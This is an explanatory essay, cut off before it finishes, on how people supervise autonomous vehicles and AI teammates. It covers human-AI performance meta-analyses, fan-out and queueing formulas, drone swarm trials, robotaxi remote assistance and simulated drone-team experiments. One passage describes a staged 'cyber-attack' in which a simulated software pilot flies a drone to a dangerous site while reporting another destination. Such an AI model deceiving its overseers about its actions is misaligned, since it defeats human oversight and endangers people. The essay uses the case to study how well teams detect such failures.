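In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It explored without serious trouble until near the end, when it took a long tunnel it had already visited instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed this mistake, and most intervened before it happened. All four tunnel systems contained a planned failure, which should have made intervention look more useful than it would in ordinary use. A novice supervising a robot that seldom fails would have many more chances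 to interrupt it needlessly.

Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. This would work when the robot is stuck against a wall, because its software can detect that it has stopped. It would not have helped when the robot entered the wrong tunnel, because the software had no indication that anything was wrong.

### Against the better of the two

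Outside robotics, researchers have compared many more combinations of people and AI with each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from sorting images to writing text. Each experiment had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

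*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A positive value means that the combination did better, and a value of 0.5 is a medium-sized difference.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
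| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them usually helped when the person was better than the AI and usually did harm when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's advice and made the final decision.

In one of the pooled results, software alone was right 73% of the time at identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another, which used photographs of birds, the software also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

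Some simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as the automation improves. Suppose the automation is right in a proportion *r* of cases, and a person corrects a proportion *c* of its mistakes but spoils a proportion *s* of its correct decisions. Then:

combined accuracy = *r* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*) × *c*

The person helps only if *c* ÷ *s* is greater than *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). If the software is right 73% of the time, the person must be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a correct decision, and if it is right 99% of the time, 99 times as likely. The formula gives all errors equal weight, but some errors in a vehicle are more serious than others. A person who wastes a few minutes on 50 occasions and prevents one fatal crash has done more good than harm.

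AI has improved greatly since June 2023, so giving a person the final say probably now reduces performance on more tasks. But the average of −0.23 should not be applied to drones. Vaccaro and her co-authors left out any task that a person or an AI could not do alone, and nobody can fly four drones through a search pattern by hand. In most of the experiments they included, the person and the AI also answered the same question, whereas in OPS-USERS the operator chose where to look and the software planned the routes. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task into parts like this. Their average was +0.22, but plausible values ranged from −0.42 to +0.87.

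A person doesn't always need to make the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining the answers of people and AI systems gave better results than either group did alone. People and AI systems made different kinds of error, which tended to cancel out. A drone crew could pool judgements in this way to identify a truck in a photograph, if there were time to collect them. Pooling would make less sense for choosing a route, because two good routes might pass on either side of a mountain and their average would go through it.

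The discouraging average may also reflect the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each decision. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and so had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

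The human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone with feedback (*g* = +0.12) and worse without it (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that the papers with feedback differed from the rest in other ways.

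Supervisors of vehicles rarely get complete feedback. Someone who sends a drone to another valley learns what was there, but not what the drone would have found on its original route. Jiang's novices learned even less, because the simulation stopped when they intervened. The operators in Brisbane came closest to complete feedback, since after supervising the robots on a course, they could watch them search it without help. Afterwards, the operators said they would intervene less often.

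## How many vehicles one person can look after

An operator who intervenes less often has time for more vehicles. Much of the saving from automation disappears if every drone or taxi still needs its own operator. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can look after without the vehicles' performance suffering. According to Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, some robots have needed two or three operators each, while in other studies one operator has controlled 12 to 16. Much of the difference comes from what the person has to do for each vehicle and how long the vehicle can wait for attention.

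### The fan-out formula

*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) describes the usual calculation, which needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to get it working properly again.

Suppose a search drone can follow its waypoints for 120 seconds, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to enter new ones. With a single drone, the operator works for 20 seconds and has 120 seconds to spare. That is enough time to serve six more drones at 20 seconds each, so the operator can manage seven:

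fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

This is a best case. The seven drones would have to need help one after another, and the operator would have to notice each one immediately and never pause between them. Nehme and Cummings describe a more cautious version, which adds the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 10 seconds on average, each interaction effectively takes 30 seconds instead of 20, and the number of drones one person can look after falls to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

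Vehicles wait mainly because they are queuing for an operator who is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. An alarm can help the operator notice sooner, but to shorten the queue, designers have to make each interaction quicker or build vehicles that need help less often. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, also measure switching time, which includes the time an operator takes to choose the next vehicle and work out what is happening to it.

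Waiting time isn't a fixed number that a designer can look up, because it grows with the number of vehicles. A standard queueing model shows how fast. Suppose the drones still run for 120 seconds and need 20 seconds of help on average, but both times vary at random. Even if the operator notices every problem at once, the queue alone produces these waits:

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
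|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 69 seconds |

The simple formula gives seven drones and no waiting. In this model, seven drones each wait about half a minute whenever they need help.

### Why operators need time to spare

In the simple formula, the operator is always busy, a utilisation of 100%. Cummings, How and their co-authors cite research in which performance dropped when utilisation rose above about 70%. Limiting the operator to 70% would reduce the number of drones from seven to 4.9, which happens to be close to the answer with a 10-second wait.

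One reason for the limit may be that waits lengthen quickly once the operator is busy most of the time, as the queueing table shows. Another is that an operator who is always working on one vehicle has no time to check the rest, and so takes longer to notice their problems. But 70% is a rule of thumb. An operator whose tasks can all wait ten minutes could probably exceed it safely, while someone handling emergencies might need to stay well below it.

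Whetten and colleagues tested what happens when operators have more spare capacity. They had 48 people search for bombs with simulated robots, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Every 30 seconds, the researchers counted how many robots each person was actively controlling. With six robots available, people working alone controlled 3.47 on average, so even they left some robots idle. Members of a pair controlled an average of 2.19 each.

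In a harder version, people had 14 robots of two kinds and looked for buried mines as well as bombs. Members of a pair felt 27% less time pressure than people working alone and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. But pairs found only 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for one person. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the map, where most mines were near doorways and the rest became increasingly hard to find. The second operator therefore contributed mainly spare attention, which an employer might not pay for on a routine search but could need when something unexpected happens.

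### What operators have managed in simulators

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) reports an experiment in which operators sent simulated vehicles into a maze to collect objects. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each vehicle still inside when time ran out. Scores were highest with four to six vehicles. Operators collected the most objects with about six vehicles, but they kept losing more vehicles as the number they controlled increased.

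Operators with eight vehicles could have done as well as with six by leaving two outside. Some did this, but many sent in too many vehicles, realised their mistake in the last minute and tried too late to get them out. Like the novices who were confident about guiding a robot through tunnels, they were poor judges of what they could handle. It would probably be safer for an employer to set the limit from test results than to let operators choose it.

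Other studies found lower limits. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues review research in which using two drones improved target tracking but three or more became difficult to manage. In another study they cite, operators of four vehicles were overloaded for most of the mission, especially when they also had to communicate with someone. The formula probably explains these limits. If tracking a moving target takes 20 seconds of attention after every 20 seconds of neglect, the fan-out is only two, even with no waiting.

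A mixed fleet makes the calculation harder because each type of vehicle has its own neglect and interaction times. Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator with different combinations of vehicles and found that the effect of mixing them depended heavily on how busy the mix kept the operator. Replacing some demanding vehicles with ones that need less attention can improve the results. But the operator also loses time when switching between types, such as a boat and an aircraft, because each requires a different way of thinking. Since no real operators were involved, the simulation is better for comparing possible fleets than for setting a safe number of vehicles.

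The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as some break down and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Changes of two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Compared with no change, adding eight or more drones made people less accurate, and removing that many made them slightly more accurate. After small reductions, people felt busier than the new number of drones would explain, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger swarm. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles a few at a time. This seems sensible, but software could usually spot a missing drone, and a seven-second clip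 can't show how people adapt over an hour. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to define one swarm size that any operator could manage, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest trials came from OFFSET, a DARPA programme to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on a team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN.

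The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a model of the town. The team did most of the planning before the mission, writing a multi-stage plan and testing it in simulation. During the mission, the commander started each stage and issued further orders, such as to survey a particular building. The commander could leave the choice of vehicles to software, which picked nearby ones with suitable cameras. The vehicles then planned their own routes and avoided obstacles, and drones with low batteries could swap places with charged ones. "The commanders weren't physically driving each individual vehicle," Adams told DroneDJ.

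The fan-out formula doesn't describe this arrangement well, because it assumes the operator deals with vehicles one by one. If a 20-second order sets ten drones to work, it takes only two seconds of the commander's time per drone. With a neglect time of 120 seconds, the formula would then give 120 ÷ 2 + 1 = 61 drones instead of seven. Group orders can therefore greatly raise fan-out, as long as the drones don't need individual help.

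On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones, so the total passed 100 only when the simulated vehicles were counted. The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared it and the researchers recorded no workload data for that shift.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. That is encouraging, but the researchers couldn't measure visual workload, an important part of the total. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. Their noise meter also kept failing. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years. The trial didn't compare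 them with ordinary soldiers or test whether two commanders working together would have done better.

Counting vehicles per operator also leaves out the rest of the team. Other people set out the vehicles, watched for safety and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A second team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, brought 274 vehicles to the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) says the team aimed to have a single operator command more than 150 of them. Here too, the operator called up tactics and software assigned the work. But the operator worked with a commander, a specialist who looked after the vehicles' health, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. That is roughly 20 vehicles for each member of the team, a figure that would matter more than the fan-out when calculating the cost.

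Adams has since described the work more cautiously than the paper's "Yes!" suggests. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she calls it a first step towards the data that large delivery fleets would need, and not "a final solution".

### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies have increased the number of vehicles per person in another way, by using remote assistance, which doesn't require anyone to watch the cars. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares the helpers for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its own agents don't follow the cars at all.

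A typical Waymo request goes through these steps, according to the company's letter to Senator Edward Markey:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a question, while continuing to drive or waiting safely.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with the right training.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, usually within seconds of the request.
4. The software checks the answer and uses or rejects it.
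5. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers.

Other companies divide the work slightly differently. Motional's car normally stops and proposes a plan, and an agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a crowded pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's usual rules. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but take no part in the driving until a car requests help.

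In terms of the fan-out formula, remote assistance removes the time a vehicle spends waiting for a person to notice a problem and leaves only the time it spends in the queue. But a car, like the robot that took the wrong tunnel, can't request help with a mistake its software hasn't detected, and no agent will be watching. A supervisor with five drones has at least some chance of noticing such a mistake.

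### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. It doesn't report how many requests the agents answer, but the staffing sets a rough upper limit on that number.

Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time. The 30 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo says only that these exchanges typically last seconds. The agents could then answer:

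70 × 0.7 × (3,600 ÷ 30) = 5,880 requests an hour

That is about two requests per vehicle per hour across 3,000 vehicles, so the average car would have to go about half an hour between requests that needed an answer.

Not every car runs at once, so the cars on the road could each receive more help than this. Distance is a better measure. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, so the agents could answer at most one request every four miles. If requests took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the limit would be one every 16 miles. The real rate could be far lower. Some of the 70 agents also belong to a team that deals with crashes, police and towing, so fewer are available for ordinary questions.

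The ratio of 43 to one also overstates how many moving cars each agent supports. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, the fleet's 24,000 miles of driving each hour would mean about 1,600 cars moving at once, or 23 per agent. That is still several times as many vehicles as most drone operators could manage in simulators, but the jobs are hardly comparable, because the agents don't plan trips or keep track of any car.

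Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 in October 2026 and reported plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. By November, the company was giving more than half a million rides a week, up from 400,000 in February. At February's ratio of agents to cars, the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, software improvements have substantially reduced requests per mile.

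### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, summarises their replies. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | Latency in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
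|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an emergency tool |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |

Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving and other kinds of help have failed. Waymo's emergency tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

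Latency matters most for remote driving. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 13 feet in that time, before the remote driver has begun to react. Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour reduces that distance to about four feet.

Nobody has established how much delay is dangerous in remote assistance. The report criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total, but the extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to study the scene and reply. A cyclist riding at 10 miles an hour covers more than 70 feet in five seconds, so even an answer from an agent in the same city may arrive out of date. It matters more whether the car checks the answer before acting on it. All seven companies say that their cars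 do, although federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

Shift lengths and breaks also vary, and could affect how many requests a person can answer well. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published evidence on how accuracy changes during a shift.

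All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. May Mobility argued that the figures would be misleading because companies count interventions differently. Waymo called its figures a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is uninformative because the software resolves most of them itself. That objection is fair, but Waymo could publish the number of answers its cars used.

Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests its cars have become much better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, because other kinds of request may have increased. Without the number of interventions per mile, outsiders can't calculate the fan-out of any of these fleets or tell whether it is improving.

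### When many cars need help at once

Staffing calculations based on averages assume that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption failed during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's remote staff faced a spike of requests from cars at dead traffic lights.

A backlog of requests can build up quickly. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request and work without a break, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment, the agents would need about seven minutes to reach them all. If each car then came to another dead traffic light after two minutes and sent another request, the queue would never clear, and a typical car would drive for two minutes and then stand for about five. The wait could be longer in practice, because only some of the agents would have the right training and cars in other cities would need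 help too.

Companies usually say that a vehicle can make itself safe if it loses its connection or a reply comes late. Aurora's trucks, for example, can pull off the freeway if no helper responds. This works well for one truck, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same district may hold up traffic and ambulances even if each car is safe. Drones have less time to wait. Those in the DARPA trial had to land within 20 minutes, so the Raytheon team had programmed them to return to the launch area without an order.

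Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and says it will bring in more, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Offering fewer rides would keep the queue from growing but would not help the cars already waiting. If each request took 30 seconds, a company would need 500 agents to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within a minute, about seven times as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Improving the software until cars could pass dead traffic lights without help would be cheaper, but engineers can prepare it only for emergencies they think of in advance.

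## Whether automation works better as a peer than as a subordinate

An operator who assigns every task can run short of time, as a remote helper can when stopped cars are waiting in a queue. Designers could save some of that time by giving the automation its own tasks to start without being asked, as a peer would. But the operator then has to keep track of what the automation is doing, and may find out too late that it has misinterpreted something.

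### Delegated tasks and preset roles

Frost and colleagues compared the two arrangements for the US Air Force, using the IMPACT control station and a simulated mission to defend a military base. As a subordinate, the teammate did only what the operator delegated. As a peer, it had preset roles and began its own tasks. Each of the 24 participants completed four 30-minute trials, which covered both arrangements in easier and harder missions. Some worked with a teammate they knew to be human, and the rest with one the researchers presented as automation.

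Preset roles did better in early ratings, giving operators less workload and better situation awareness. Operators who had to delegate sometimes became so overloaded that they handed over tasks the teammate could not do. This suggests that delegation can go wrong because choosing what to hand over takes attention, and operators have the least to spare when they most need help. In the final results, from 2019, teams with preset roles did better on every performance measure, again with less workload.

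This is good evidence for settling the division of work in advance, but weaker evidence for using software as a peer, because a hidden person played the automation and judged when each task should begin. That may also be why teams performed equally well with the "automated" teammate and the openly human one. Participants still rated the openly human teammate as more trustworthy and reliable, perhaps partly because teams with that teammate exchanged more messages.

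The experiment also changed two things at once, because preset roles both let the teammate take the initiative and spared the operator from allocating tasks during the mission. An operator who gave a subordinate standing orders before take-off might get much of the same benefit. A division of work that suits a planned base defence could also become a burden if the mission changed and nobody's role covered the new task.

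Rebensky and colleagues had participants do four surveillance missions, each with four simulated teammates, and varied how much of the decision-making the teammates did from mission to mission. According to the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which helped build the simulation, more autonomy reduced workload and improved performance but may have made people complacent. Supervisors of highly automated systems also become complacent, so calling the automation a teammate evidently doesn't remove the problem.

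### A software pilot with two human colleagues

Few researchers have put real software into a team as a full member. The US Air Force Research Laboratory spent years building a program that could do a drone pilot's job and discuss it with teammates. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes what happened when the program joined two people in a simulator.

The team's job was to photograph targets on the ground. For each target, three members had to exchange information in a particular order:

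1. The navigator tells the pilot where to go next and what limits apply to speed and altitude.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. The photographer takes the picture and tells the other two whether it is good enough to move on.

They communicated only by text chat. If the photographer asked for a lower altitude too late, the drone would already have passed the target.

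The software pilot ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, perception and action. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could fly between waypoints, read its colleagues' messages, and decide when to send its own. It was therefore much closer to a peer than a planner that proposes routes and waits for approval would be.

Cooke and her co-authors compared three types of team, with ten teams of each type. In the first, the software was the pilot. In the second, the pilot was a person as inexperienced as the rest of the team. In the third, an experimenter acted as an expert pilot and followed a script for asking the right colleague for the right information in good time. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

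| Average score | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance (from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own performance (from 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (from 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, as observers rated it (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The team performance score combined the rate of good photographs, the number of missed targets and the time spent with a warning or alarm showing. The gap between 293 and 249 could easily be chance, so the teams with software did about as well as the novices. But they were reliably less efficient at each target, and the software was a worse pilot than the novices. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reached the same verdict in the journal version of the study, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. They saw potential for software as a full teammate but thought it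 needed to get better at teamwork.

The expert's teams scored 60% higher than the novices' teams, although their navigators and photographers had no more experience. Part of the difference came from better flying, but the teamwork ratings suggest that much of it came from the expert asking teammates for things at the right moment. The expert's teams also improved over the missions, while the teams with software scored lower on the last mission than on the first.

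The averages probably overstate how well the software performed. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time, and an 8% failure rate would matter a good deal to an operator. The researchers treated the team scores from those missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, so the team average mostly describes the software when it was working.

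### Where the communication failed

The software pilot could fly well enough without people. It averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two roles, well above the novice pilots, but only 608 with human teammates. The breakdowns may explain some of the drop, but the program also had to process messages that people wrote carelessly and sent at awkward times.

The researchers knew that language would be a problem, so they gave the navigator and photographer written instructions to use full, unambiguous sentences and put everything about a waypoint into one message. If the navigator described the next waypoint in two messages, and the photographer's request about the current one arrived in between, the software might apply the request to the wrong waypoint. The instructions also warned that "haere", a misspelling of the waypoint H-area, was likely to cause confusion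 because it looked so much like "here".

These limitations no longer apply, since current language models handle misspellings and shorthand easily. But the teams also had trouble with timing, which a better vocabulary would do less to fix.

Good teams learn to send information before anyone asks for it. Teams with the expert pilot exchanged an average of 25.5 status updates, compared with 19.3 for teams with a novice and 14.9 for teams with the software. The teams with software also had to repeat requests more often. In teams with a human pilot, the number of questions about what others were doing fell over the five missions, from 14.2 to 7.4 with novices and from 17.9 to 12.7 with the expert, as one would expect when people learn to anticipate each other. With the software pilot, the number hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8.

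In Cooke and colleagues' counts, the teams with software asked fewer questions than the human teams and also volunteered less information. Cooke and colleagues describe these teams as pulling information from one another more than pushing it, but they seem to have mostly talked less. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a summary of this research, also reports that the human teams both asked and volunteered more. It traces the trouble to the program, which could ask for what the pilot needed but contained very little about what the navigator and photographer needed, or when.

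That gap mattered most when something unexpected happened. The researchers sometimes added a new target during a mission, and the team had to pass on the news and change its plan. A team's odds of dealing with such events were about four times as high with the expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. The difference between the software and the novices could be due to chance. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, describes another study of the same task in which software teammates were slower to respond to changes.

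The researchers also tried to measure whether a team's communication was too rigid or too loose. They recorded who sent a message in each minute of a mission, then looked for patterns that came up again later:

determinism = recurrences that form part of a longer repeated sequence ÷ all recurrences

Determinism ranges from 0% for a team that never repeats itself to 100% for one that repeats the same sequence perfectly. Of three example teams, the one with the software pilot scored 52%, the one with a novice 34% and the one with the expert 47%. The researchers concluded that good teams fall in the middle, regular enough for members to know what to expect but flexible enough to adapt. This is plausible, but the repetition in the software team's example tended to come from periods when nobody wrote anything, so a high score may reflect silence more than a rigid routine.

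### Teams that only believed the pilot was software

Before the software was ready, the same group tested whether believing that a teammate is software changes how people behave. Twenty teams of three did the drone task, each with an inexperienced human pilot in a separate room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the teams that the pilot was a computer, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person at another site.

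Teams scored almost the same on average whether they believed the pilot was a computer (256) or not (259). But those who believed it was a computer liked the pilot more, were more eager to work with the same one again, and reported less workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers saw as a wish to control the automation, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A later analysis of the same teams found that those who believed the pilot was a computer planned less and were less efficient at the targets.

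The deception was far from perfect. 90% of the navigators and photographers in the computer group said yes when asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human. The question was leading, so some may have begun to suspect only when they read it.

In this method, called the Wizard of Oz technique, a hidden person plays the machine. Researchers can use it to study automation that nobody can build yet, but the supposed machine that people react to has a human's common sense. Of the three drone-team experiments in the 2019 summary, only the one with the ACT-R pilot used real software. The other two relied on a hidden person, as did Frost and colleagues. Results from such experiments are best read as what teams could achieve if the software were as good as the person playing it.

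The belief experiment also shows why participants' ratings are poor evidence of whether automation works better as a peer. People can like a colleague more and feel less busy even when the team's photographs are no better.

### When the teammate is the one that fails

In the third drone-team experiment, a trained experimenter imitated a software pilot with a limited vocabulary, and the researchers deliberately made things go wrong. Twenty teams, each with two participants, flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions one or two weeks apart. They faced three kinds of failure:

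- **Automation failure:** part of a display stopped showing correct information, such as the distance to the target.
- **Autonomy failure:** the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a colleague needed.
- **Cyber-attack:** near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew the drone to a site known to be dangerous while reporting that it was going somewhere else.

Teams became more efficient with practice and volunteered more information. They also overcame more of the display failures as the missions went on. But they overcame fewer of the pilot's own failures, and they did badly against the cyber-attack.

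This result is worrying for anyone who wants automation to be a peer. An automated peer that misinterprets an instruction can keep sending sensible messages, which makes the failure harder to recognise than a blank display. The teams did not get better at noticing failures as they gained experience. However, the later failures may have been harder, and the attack came only once, during the busiest mission, so the teams had no chance to learn from it.

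A comparison of two teams from that last mission suggests what successful teams did differently. In a team that performed well, all three members sent more messages during each failure, and they overcame every one, including the attack. A team that performed poorly discussed the display failure and solved it, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure, and its photographer seems not to have noticed the attack. Two teams are too few to establish a rule, but a designer could reasonably have the software prompt a quiet colleague to check its position.

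*Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) also links trust to performance. In this similar experiment, a hidden person again played the software pilot, and the teams that performed worst trusted the pilot less than the other teams did. This doesn't show that trust improves performance, because people who see a mission going badly have good reason to trust their pilot less.

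None of these experiments counted accidents. The closest measure was the time a team spent with a warning or alarm showing, which was only one part of a score weighted mostly toward taking photographs quickly. These scores might not reveal it if a peer that helped a team work faster also made flying more dangerous.

### NASA's ground stations

NASA has taken a more practical approach, adding teamwork-inspired features to ground stations and asking professionals to use them. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a station where one person follows up to 30 airliners and helps their pilots when something goes wrong. If a flight has to land early, software ranks the possible airports by weather, distance, fuel, runways and other factors.

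The teaming version added three features. The operator could see the factors behind each recommendation, expressed in plain measurements such as nautical miles instead of abstract scores. The operator could also change each factor's weight and rerun the search. An electronic checklist showed which steps belonged to the person and which to the automation.

In one of the researchers' examples, a passenger became seriously ill over the western United States. The software ranked Cheyenne first, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who saw only the ranking might wonder why the aircraft should fly past Denver. The table of factors makes the reason obvious, and an operator who thinks flying time matters more can change the weights.

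Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each worked with and without these additions for 50 minutes, making about six diversions each time. All six preferred the teaming version. On a scale from 1 to 9, their confidence in the airports they chose rose from 6.3 to 7.8. Their ratings of the software's recommendations also rose, from 5.3 to 6.7, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

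Greater confidence is useful only if the choices warrant it, and these ratings don't measure whether they did. Both versions also used the same recommendation software and gave some reasons for the selected airport. The additions were tested together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the adjustable weights from the convenience of an on-screen checklist. Some of the experts remained wary, and one said the software still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

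The station's voice announcements played while the operator and the pilot were speaking, whereas a human colleague would normally wait for a pause.

The diversion software is an assistant, apart from its interruptions, if judged by who may start or refuse a task. It produces a ranking when the operator asks for one, and the operator decides. A later NASA system takes slightly more initiative. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire.

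With the assistant on, the screen showed a risk score from 0 to 100 for the mission, and a chat message reported each change. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as landing all the drones, and selected it in a menu for the pilot to approve. The pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. Without the assistant, the pilot had to notice the trouble and find the right response in the same menu. In the simpler scenario, one drone's battery drained too fast, while in the harder one, worsening visibility affected all four drones.

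| Average rating | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust in the automation (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.3 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable, nor was any difference in the pilots' measured performance. There were some signs that pilots preferred having the assistant.

With ten people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The task may also have been too easy, because workload was low in both versions and an assistant can't relieve pilots who aren't busy. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, so the pilots had little time to become bored and miss the first signs of trouble, which is when an unprompted warning would be most valuable. The researchers scripted the risk scores and messages, so the trial could not show how well real software would detect a developing problem.

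Professionals like teaming features, which matters if an employer wants staff to use a new system, but researchers have not yet shown that the features help them fly or divert aircraft better. The two NASA trials are fairly typical in this respect.

### Automation that gives its reasons

An explanation should help a person accept the software's good recommendations and reject its bad ones, which is a more specific purpose than making the software seem like a colleague. A trial can test whether explanations do this only if some of the recommendations are wrong.

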